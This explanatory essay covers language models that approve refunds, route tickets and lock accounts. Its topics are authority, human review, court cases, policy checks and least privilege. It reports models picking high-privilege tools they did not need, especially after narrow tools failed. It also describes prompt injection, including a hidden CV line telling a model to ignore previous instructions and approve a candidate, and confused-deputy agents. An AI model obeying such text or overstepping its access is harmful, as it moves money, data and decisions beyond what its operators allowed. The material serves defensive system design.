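# Language models in approvals, tickets, messages and security actions: limited authority, explanation and recovery

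## What a decision feature is and how it differs from a prompt and its answer

A decision feature is a part of a software product in which a language model's output changes what the product approves, routes, sends, grants or blocks. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Most people know these models through chatbots, where someone types a prompt and reads the answer. In a decision feature, other software acts on the answer. Typical uses are sorting support tickets, approving invoices, replying to customers and locking accounts that seem hijacked.

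### When other software reads the answer

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a store owes her a refund. She can question or ignore the answer, and no money moves until somebody at the store agrees. If the same sentence fills a field that payment software reads, the money leaves within seconds. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026) note in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* that, in IT operations, proposing a repair and executing one can look identical as text, but the meaning changes once the output can trigger a tool. They also distinguish a decision's purpose from the system that receives it. A wrong diagnosis is recoverable if it only delays the technicians, but far more serious if it triggers an automatic rollback.

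The output also lasts longer than a chat answer. "Refund denied, suspected abuse" stays in the customer's file, where an employee may read it as fact three months later. The customer never saw the prompt and doesn't know there was one, so she can't rephrase it as a chatbot user can after noticing that the model has misread a question.

A decision feature can also repeat an error many times. If a badly worded instruction causes the model to misclassify one kind of message, it will misclassify most messages of that kind until someone notices. The output may also go to another program rather than a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and takes them through other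 software. The company gives this one broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and over time other agents come to rely on whatever it outputs. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

In many products, a person still reviews the model's output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) attributes the wide adoption of coding assistants to this review, since they were useful despite their errors because a programmer checked the code first. The paper contrasts them with customer-service chatbots, whose replies go out in the company's name with nobody checking them. Such a chatbot looks like chat, but it is a decision feature because it determines what the company sends.

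Some features are decision features even though nobody thought of them that way. A priority label that sorts a queue, for example, determines who waits until tomorrow. Aalto University's course material *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* gives the example of a support assistant that creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, which already amounts to an operational decision. If the software instead prints a draft ticket and asks the operator to confirm it, the operator remains in charge. It is harder to say how much that confirmation changes in practice, and the law has its own tests for this.

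### One case through the parts

Take an invented retailer whose support desk runs on such a feature. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $60 back. Her case passes through seven parts:

1. The input is her message, along with the order number and a photo.
2. Software retrieves documents that bear on the case: the order record, the returns policy, her earlier tickets. It joins them to the retailer's own instructions in a single prompt.
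3. The model processes the prompt.
4. Its output is the proposal: refund $60 on this order, reason "arrived damaged." Nothing has happened yet.
5. The policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model, compares the proposal with fixed rules. Does the order exist? Did she pay at least $60? It allows the proposal, refuses it or escalates it to a person.
6. The executor, the one component that holds the key to the payment system, submits the refund.
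7. The effect is that $60 leaves the retailer's account, the ticket closes and an email goes out.

A fault can enter well before the model runs. If the retrieved returns policy is last year's, the model may apply it correctly and still produce the wrong refund. The model also works from a processed version of the case and may never receive the original. In an invoice workflow discussed again below, it receives only the text that character-recognition software extracted from the uploaded file, so if the software misreads a smudged digit, the model gets the wrong number.

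A proposal usually reaches the executor through a tool call. The developer describes an operation, such as "issue refund," and the fields it needs. The model can then output a structured request that fills in those fields. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model never runs anything on its own; the developer's code runs the operation, or in some cases Anthropic's servers do. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division, in which the model passes data and the application's code takes the action. A policy check fits naturally between the request and the code that fulfills it, but developers don't have to add one. Without it, the proposal takes effect within a fraction of a second, so the distinction between proposal and effect makes no practical difference.

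Credentials are the keys, tokens or passwords that one system uses to identify itself to another. The payment system in the kettle case has no access to the prompt and cannot check whether a refund is justified. It issues the refund if it receives a valid key and a well-formed request. It therefore matters which component holds the key and which actions the key authorizes.

Prompt injection is text in the input that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. This can happen because a language model, unlike a database that keeps commands and data strictly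 apart, receives one stream of text and predicts the next piece, with no built-in boundary between the developer's words and anyone else's. David C thinks it very possible that this weakness will never be fully fixed. When a model has tools attached, he advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

At the retailer, every customer message is text from a stranger and may be an attack, but the model can also make the same bad refund call by misreading an honest message. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, covers both cases. It defines the vulnerability as whatever lets unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The usual root causes are too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and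 a product can have any one of them without the others.

### Permission, authority and autonomy

In computer security, a program's permissions are the things it may do directly, while its authority is everything it can cause, including through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two users and a password file. Alice may read the file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read it without having permission. Karp (2026), writing on a mailing list for specialists in this kind of access control, gave a shorter example. If you have permission to call a service, and that service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make the update.

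The retailer's feature might have permission only to write "damaged: yes" on a ticket, while a separate program refunds all tickets with that mark every night. The feature would then have the authority to issue refunds, even though its list of permissions doesn't mention them. People can gain authority through a feature in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the insider could not have done directly. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

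Not everyone uses the words this way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "authority" for what a responsible person has allowed, as distinct from what an agent is technically able to do. In its example, a research agent can construct a valid request to a stockbroker, but its rules prohibit placing orders. The paper is right that having a tool does not amount to being allowed to use it, but in practice the effect of a prohibition depends on how it is enforced. If it is a sentence in the prompt, a misreading or an injected instruction can still produce the order, so the agent still has the authority to trade in Miller and Shapiro's sense. The agent lacks that authority if the executor has no key to the brokerage and there is no other route to it.

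Autonomy is how far a feature may use its authority without a person deciding the case. Suppose the executor can refund up to $100. An employee approves every refund in March, but only those above $50 in April. The feature's autonomy has increased, while its authority has stayed the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers should choose the level of autonomy deliberately, as a design decision separate from how capable the model is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels and observes that the typical failure changes across them. When the agent only advises, bad advice can make a person's decision worse. At the top level, the organization has delegated the decision itself, and failures come from gaps in policy and accountability.

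An agent's autonomy can also rise without a change to its design. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%.

### How often a person stands in between

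*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) is the broadest study of how people connect these systems. It covers 6,003 public templates that use a language model in n8n, an open-source platform where users automate office work by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box does one job, such as reading a mailbox or writing to a database. The researchers' program started at each model box and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for a box that touches an outside service through an email, chat message, web request or database entry. It also recorded what lay between the two boxes.

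| What lies between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only (a condition, a parser, a validation step) | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A human gate on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| The program found no path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The program could not trace the model's place in the workflow | 372 | 6.20% |

The first two rows add up to 68.3%, so in about two-thirds of the templates, model output can reach an outside action and the program detected no human gate.

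That share needs careful reading, partly because "logic" includes a parser that confirms only that the output has the right fields and doesn't check whether a refund is due. The 2.8% could be too low or too high. The program counted a human gate only when it found an approval component or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval," so it may have missed informal ones. But it also labeled a whole template as gated if a single path had a gate, even if another path ran straight to an action. "Outside action" is a broad category. One of the templates sorts Gmail messages and saves replies as drafts, which harm nobody until a person sends them, but a count based on the type of box may group it with templates that send messages immediately.

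The figures on error handling look worse. Of the 6,003 templates, 1,829 have some error handling, and in 684 (11% of the total) Tang and colleagues could trace it to model output. Most of it consists of settings such as "retry" or "continue anyway," which deal with a step that crashes. They don't catch a proposal that is well formed but wrong, because it causes no crash. The study's invoice template is among the more careful ones. Its code repairs the model's output, looks for duplicates, compares the result with existing records and sends doubtful cases to a person on Slack, but it does not compare the extracted amount with the invoice itself.

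Templates don't show how companies actually run their workflows. They contain no credentials, no live outputs and no count of how many companies use them, so a tutorial that nobody uses counts as much as a workflow that handles a thousand invoices a day. A company may also have added an approval step after downloading a template, or have a clerk who reads the outbox each evening. Tang and colleagues present the numbers as evidence about design and say they did not measure how autonomously the workflows run.

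Evidence from live systems is more reassuring. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' software made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions, such as an email to a customer. But Anthropic's own model classified these calls, and it did so for each call in isolation. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer is often at the keyboard, and no more than a few percent came from customer service.

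*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, 86 of them with deployed systems, and included 20 long interviews. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), the study found that 68% of production agents run at most ten steps before they need a human, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate them. This suggests that builders do limit how much their agents do without people. A limit on steps gives a refund desk little protection, though, because an agent can pay out a refund in one step.

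### The support desk in numbers

The running example from here on is the invented retailer from the kettle case. Its figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The desk handles 2,000 cases a day. In 1,400 of them, the feature only routes or answers the message. Another 500 are refunds averaging $60 each, or $30,000 a day. In the last 100, the feature flags a customer's account as possibly taken over by someone else and locks it.

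Two percent of the proposals are wrong, or 40 a day. If the errors fall evenly, 28 are misrouted messages and bad answers, 10 concern refunds and 2 are account locks. If all ten refund errors pay out money the retailer did not owe, they cost about $600 a day. Two wrong locks a day shut customers out of their own accounts 730 times a year. The reverse error, in which the model mistakes a hijacked account for a forgotten password, is harder to see because the case sits among the 1,400 routine ones. These figures also depend on an ordinary day, with no outdated returns policy among the retrieved documents and no customer who has found a sentence that reliably produces refunds.

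Most users would consider a chatbot fairly good if it were right 98% of the time. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, organizations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Routing probably qualifies and a $60 refund might, but locking someone out of an account does not seem to.

The retailer needs to answer four questions before it switches the feature on. What may the feature do, given the keys its executor holds and the programs that act on its output? How much can go wrong before someone or something stops it? When a customer asks why her account is locked, can the retailer find out why the feature made that decision and tell her truthfully? How does the retailer put right a wrong refund or lock that has already taken effect?

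## When a recommendation becomes a decision

The retailer could put an employee at the end of the process. The model proposes a refund or a lock, she clicks "approve," and if a customer complains, the retailer answers that a person signed, so the model only advised. This defense rests on four premises, and each can fail at an ordinary support desk:

1. *She had the authority to decide.* She may have a limit of $100 while the software lets her click through a $400 refund. Or the account may lock after ten minutes whether she clicks or not.
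2. *She saw the evidence.* If her screen shows the model's summary of the photo and not the photo, she can check only whether the summary supports the proposal. It usually will, because the same model wrote both.
3. *She could refuse.* A "reject" button means little if a supervisor reverses every rejection, or if rejecting takes a written justification and approving takes one click.
4. *She sometimes did refuse.* If she never has, the retailer has only its own word that she could.

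A history of refusals is evidence for the other premises, but it isn't strictly necessary, since a reviewer whose model made no mistakes would have nothing to refuse. The refusals must also have taken effect, as a lawsuit over American research grants showed.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that pays for scholarship, archives and public programs. Congress gave the power to award its grants to a chairperson, who must normally hear from an expert council first. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received letters ending their grants, worth over $100 million in total. The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. The fullest account comes from McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the grantees' lawsuit, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

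After President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the endowment's own staff began the review by rating every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created that year. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "equality" and "gay," and had put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants."

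Fox next turned to the grants the staff had marked "not applicable." He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered "Yes," with the tag "#DEI," for a study of how the plastics industry pushed cities to rewrite their building codes. It gave the same answer for a plan to digitize a medical library's flap books, saying the plan promoted inclusivity in digitization. Such answers were likely because the question was whether a project related to diversity "at all," and almost anything in the humanities does in some way. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also produced the reasons its user seemed to want. That is plausible,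 but she cited no test of it, such as giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a neutrally worded question.

Fox merged the answers with the staff's ratings and sent McDonald the lists. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. On April 1 he emailed Fox that projects should keep their funding if the rationale made clear they had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Einstein.

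On paper, McDonald nearly satisfies the retailer's four premises. Congress had given his office the power over grants, he had a spreadsheet of reasons, and he objected to some of the terminations. But the reasons were one line each, he didn't know where they came from, and his objections changed nothing. He later testified that he "was the final decider." McMahon gave that testimony little weight, partly because he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't, and she called his name on the letters a "fig leaf." In a separate case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory."

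### The ruling and its remedy

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees. She held that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, that the terminations violated the First Amendment by penalizing viewpoints, and that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The government had argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" and that its use excused nothing.

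Neither McDonald's signature nor ChatGPT's classification shifted responsibility for the decision away from Fox and Cavanaugh, who had chosen the tool, written the question and acted on the answers. A retailer would be repeating the two arguments that failed in this case if it blamed an employee for approving a bad refusal and then blamed the model for proposing it.

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and without legal effect. She ordered the government to rescind the letters and notify every affected grantee of the ruling. She also permanently barred it from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds, and from using the terminations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay anyone. A grantee who wants money owed under a grant agreement may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims. Thirteen months had passed by the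 time she ruled. One scholar had lost the fellowship his grant was meant to fund, and others said they had arranged leave from their teaching jobs.

The government had 60 days to appeal, and WTOP News reported that it was not clear on the day of the ruling whether it would. An appeals court could disagree with McMahon on the constitutional questions or on whether the case belonged in her court. Her account of who chose the grants would be harder to reject, because it rests largely on DOGE's own emails and the defendants' testimony.

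### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. A company could easily avoid the rule if one employee's click were enough to make a decision no longer solely automated.

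The EU Court of Justice considered this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay their debts and sells that score to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons) to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

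The court had two main reasons. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases." According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, this finding turned the score into a decision. Second, people would lose protection under any other reading. The GDPR gives someone subject to an automated decision the right to meaningful information about its logic. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could have asked only the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

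As a result, the credit agency must comply with Article 22 as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The judges then sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

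A recommendation can meet this test even when every premise about the signer holds. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* observes that people at the banks may well have been involved, but they followed the score almost every time. A loan officer could have full authority, the whole file and a working "reject" button, and the score would still count as a decision if she nearly always followed it.

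The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and its finding about refusals concerned only low scores, so it doesn't show that a high score led to a loan. SCHUFA also sold its scores to other companies, whereas the retailer both runs the model and employs the reviewer, so the more natural question there is whether the reviewer had enough real influence that the decision wasn't solely automated. The effect on the person must also be significant. Refusing a $60 refund probably doesn't meet that test, but locking someone out of an account that holds her money or business records could.

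The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act permits more of these decisions than before, provided that the company offers safeguards such as a way to contest them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the EU version so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal would let companies automate more decisions, but it would not settle how much a human reviewer has to do.

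### Answering for a message

Often nobody signs off on a message before it is sent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

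The Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and said that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case offers little guidance on language models in particular.

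The case is still useful for a support desk because the customer bought a ticket after reading a sentence, without any software paying out money or any employee approving anything. If the retailer's feature tells someone that she can return a kettle after 60 days, the retailer may have to honor that or compensate her for relying on it, even if the executor has no access to the payment system.

### Measuring the influence of a proposal

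The courts inferred influence from testimony and another court's findings, but the retailer can measure it. The most obvious measure is the share of proposals that reviewers overturn. Suppose employees check all 500 refunds a day, of which 10 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would overturn 2% of them, so a low rate could mean that the model is accurate and the reviewer careful, or just that the reviewer is careless. Small samples are even less informative. If errors fall at random, an employee who checks 50 refunds has a 36% chance of seeing no wrong ones.

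A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a recommendation has become the decision. Long before DOGE, the humanities endowment's chairs rarely overturned its expert council's recommendations. Adam Wolfson, a senior official there, testified that they accepted more than 90% of them because they trusted the peer review behind them. McMahon described this as the normal process working as intended. In the SCHUFA case, however, a similar pattern of agreement helped show that the score was the decision.

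It is more useful alongside an independent count of errors. Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 approved refunds against the original photos and orders and finds 38 that the retailer shouldn't have paid. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, about 40 bad proposals would have reached the reviewers, so they stopped only about two. The retailer should also count changes in each direction separately, since employees may readily turn a refusal into a refund but almost never do the reverse.

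Time per case is better evidence that an employee skipped a review than that she did one. If one employee handles all 500 refunds in an eight-hour day, she has less than 58 seconds for each. If opening the order and looking at the photo takes 30 seconds and her median approval takes four, she isn't doing that in most cases. A median of 50 seconds wouldn't establish that she is, because she may be answering email with the case open or reading the model's summary slowly. A log of which documents she opened helps, although she may open a photo without examining it.

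The most direct way to measure a recommendation's influence is to hide it from the reviewer in a random share of cases and compare the outcomes. Suppose employees now decide whether to lock the 100 accounts a day that the feature flags as hijacked. For 50 days, the retailer hides the model's recommendation and explanation for 20 of the 100, chosen at random, which gives 1,000 hidden cases and 4,000 visible ones. If employees lock 97% of accounts when they see the recommendation and 80% when they don't, seeing it changes the outcome in at least 17% of cases, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

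This comparison shows the model's influence, but not which group of decisions was better. The model's advice may have pointed employees to a suspicious login they would otherwise have missed, or led them to lock out honest customers. To find out, the retailer has to follow the accounts until their owners prove who they are. The hiding is also incomplete, because the employee knows that the feature flagged every case she sees and may be inclined to lock the account before reading anything. Mixing in some accounts that the feature didn't flag would reduce this problem.

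The grants case shows why a decision that matches a recommendation may not have been caused by it. ChatGPT's "yes" may not have been decisive, even though grants with the DEI label were marked for termination. DOGE also ended grants that nobody had marked as DEI, enough that McMahon certified a separate subclass for those grantees. If about 97% of the grants were going to end anyway, many that got a "yes" might also have ended after a "no". That can no longer be tested, and the ruling didn't depend on it, because the government had still used the label as a ground for ending grants.

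### Three hard cases

*Ranking a queue.* The model orders 400 waiting tickets by urgency, and employees answer them from the top. If they can finish all 400 by noon, the ranking is little more than advice, since employees decide every ticket themselves. If they can finish only 300 in a day, the ranking determines which 100 customers wait, and no employee has reviewed that choice because nobody opened those tickets. If new tickets keep ranking above them, some may wait a week. One could be from the customer whose hijacked account the model misclassified as a forgotten password, and a thief could be spending her store credit in the meantime. The overturn rate doesn't measure this problem because employees have no proposal to reject. The retailer could instead shuffle the order for a random sample of tickets and see how the outcomes change.

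*Drafting a message that is always sent.* An employee decides to refuse a refund, the model writes the letter, and she sends it unchanged, as she has with every draft this month. The model therefore determines what the customer is told, which may include a reason the employee never had in mind or an offer of a discount on the next order. After *Moffatt*, the retailer should assume it is responsible for such an offer. Counting all edits is misleading if most of them only fix a greeting. It is better to count changes to amounts, promises, deadlines and reasons, and to check whether employees catch a wrong one.

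*Setting a ticket's priority.* The label "low" can be advice or a decision, depending on how it is used, as with the "damaged: yes" mark that a nightly program turned into refunds. If the label only changes the color of an icon, it is advice that an employee can ignore. If another program closes low-priority tickets after 14 days without a reply, the label is a decision that leaves some complaints unanswered. The team that built the labeling feature may not know about that program, which a different team could add a year later.

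## Limiting what the feature may do

The quickest way for the retailer to limit its feature is to write the limit into the prompt: "Never refund more than $100, and only refund the customer's own orders." The model will usually comply. But as with the research agent that was told not to trade, the model both reads the rule and writes the proposal, so a misreading or an injected instruction can still produce a $400 refund.

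### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, they argue that a prompt cannot enforce anything, and that enforcement needs an independent component that can block a call whatever the model proposes. They still see value in training models to follow rules, because it reduces the number of bad proposals that component has to catch.

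High compliance isn't enough when someone is looking for the exceptions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a gatekeeper correctly denies 99% of unauthorized requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%. If a fraudster sends the retailer 100 tickets, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the prompt's rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. He can then reuse the wording that worked.

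A rule can also drop out of the text that the model receives. When a task runs long, software often condenses the earlier conversation to make room. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which these summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Support tickets are short, so this probably matters less for the retailer. The paper also cites a more relevant study of rule files, the standing instructions that developers write for agents. The study found that 84–96% of the security rules in these files had no matching control in the surrounding software, so those limits held only as long as the model followed them.

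### From a proposal to a payment

The alternative is to let the model propose whatever it likes and have other components determine what happens. This takes four steps.

One way to limit the feature is a typed proposal, a tool call in which each field accepts only one kind of value, such as an order number or an amount. The choice of fields also limits what the model can propose. If a refund proposal has no field for a bank account, the model cannot propose a new recipient, and the executor returns the money to the card used for the payment.

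Next, code checks the form of the proposal. The amount must be a number, the order number must have the right length, and the action must be on the list. This catches garbled output, but a well-formed proposal can still name an order that doesn't exist.

The policy check then compares the proposal with facts that the check must fetch itself. If the form had a field for "customer verified," the model would fill it in from the ticket, where the customer may have written that an employee verified her yesterday. Surapani and colleagues warn about decisions that rest on information from the model those decisions are supposed to govern. The retailer's check should therefore take the customer's identity from her login and the price from the order database.

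Some refund decisions depend on facts that no database records, such as whether a photo shows a cracked kettle. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise for these cases, in which a model extracts one attribute, such as "damage visible: yes," and fixed rules determine what follows from it. The rules stay predictable, but a wrong attribute still leads to a wrong refund.

The executor comes last, and its credential should be as narrow as the payment system permits. The retailer's key might allow only refunds of up to $100 on existing payments. The payment system would then reject a $400 refund even if a bug in the policy check let it through. If a payment provider offers only a key that can do everything, the retailer can keep the key inside one small program, where the rest of the product can't read it, but that program's code is then the only limit on how the key is used.

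It is useful to have both a policy check and a narrow key, because the check has more information about the task and the key is harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a product can check a call. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the resource is harder to bypass but often receives only the name of whoever holds the credential. The payment system can't distinguish the kettle ticket from any other. The policy check can, but it is useless if the model has another way to access the money, such as a general tool for web requests and a copy of the payment key in a file it can read.

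### The refund rule

Written as pseudocode, which is code simplified for human readers, the retailer's rule could look like this:

```
check_refund(proposal, ticket):
    customer = ticket.logged_in_customer
    order    = order_database.find(proposal.order_number)

    if order does not exist:           REFUSE
    if order.buyer is not customer:    REFUSE
    if proposal.amount <= 0:           REFUSE

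    refunded = payment_system.total_refunded(order)
    if refunded + proposal.amount > order.amount_paid:

REFUSE

    recent = payment_system.count_refunds(customer, last 90 days)
    if proposal.amount <= 100
       and refunded == 0
       and recent < 2:                 ALLOW

    otherwise:                         ESCALATE
```

The proposal supplies only the order number and the amount. Everything else comes from the retailer's own systems. Here are three cases:

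| Proposal | Facts the system fetches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 for a cracked kettle | Her order, $60 paid, no earlier refunds | Allow |
| Refund $95 for a blender, after text in the ticket told the model to refund that order number | Another customer's order | Refuse |
| Refund $240 for a faulty coffee machine | Her order, $240 paid, no earlier refunds | Escalate |

In the blender case, the result would be the same whatever the reason for the bad proposal, even if the model had mistyped the order number. The owner of the coffee machine may well deserve her money, but a person decides whether she gets it because the amount is above $100.

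The last line of the rule sends any combination that its author didn't foresee to a person. A rule that listed the forbidden refunds and allowed all others would also allow any that the author forgot to list.

The rule can fail if two tickets about the same kettle arrive together, because the check might approve both before the payment system records either refund. To prevent this, the retailer has to make the check and the payment a single step, so that the first refund is on record before the second ticket is checked. The rule also checks each refund separately, so it would approve $60 claims from a thousand different customers. Preventing that takes a cap on the number of refunds or the total amount refunded.

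### Least privilege at five levels

Least privilege means that a program should hold only the privileges its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in 1975, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying those principles to agents. Few systems follow least privilege in practice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

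Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at five levels:

1. *Which tools the model can see.* *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as authority that an agent holds all the time. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming assistant that has to summarize the open issues of one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools for that project. With one common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can reach. Similarly, the support desk has no use for a tool that changes prices.

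2. *Whether this step needs the tool.* Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, give the example of a plan that first calculates a total and then emails it. The email tool should be unavailable during the calculation, so that an injected instruction can't use it. The retailer could likewise withhold the refund tool until its software has matched the ticket to an order.

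3. *The arguments.* Surapani and colleagues criticize products that shorten the list of tools but leave each remaining tool broadly powerful. The refund rule works at this level. So does *ToolMinimize* (2026), a privacy tool that intercepts every call after the model has filled in the arguments and before anything runs.

4. *The data that comes back.* An order record may contain an address, a phone number and part of a card number, while the model needs only the item, the date and the price. Zhang and colleagues place a "data minimizer" between a user's stored profile and a temporary agent that does a single task. The model can't leak data in a reply if it never received that data.

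5. *What a sub-agent may receive.* An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which can delegate further. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes, authority then flows along a chain in which every link is open to attack. If the support agent asks a sub-agent to summarize a long complaint, the sub-agent needs the text but not the refund tool. Ordinary code can enforce this by checking that a sub-agent never holds more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

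All five levels are harder to apply to an agent with varied work, because an assistant that only needs to read today may have to repair code tomorrow. Parkinson and colleagues propose lending the agent extra authority for short periods, at a "price" that rises with the power of the access it requests. They present this as a concept and haven't tested how well it works. A refund desk needs this less because its tasks barely change from day to day.

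### When the model chooses the more powerful tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer can give a model both narrow and broad tools and rely on it to pick a narrow one. It used 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including databases, business and health care. Each scenario had six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Two models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a calendar reader and a workspace tool that also opens email and files. The agents had up to five turns, and the researchers made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors such as a lost connection.

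Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 others after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. Another low-privilege tool was still available when it switched.

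Prompting models to prefer low privileges and retry before escalating reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools, but less so once tools had failed. General safety training didn't reliably reduce it. After one such training, a Qwen model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at this problem worked better, though Qwen3-8B still used powerful tools unnecessarily in 27% of scenarios.

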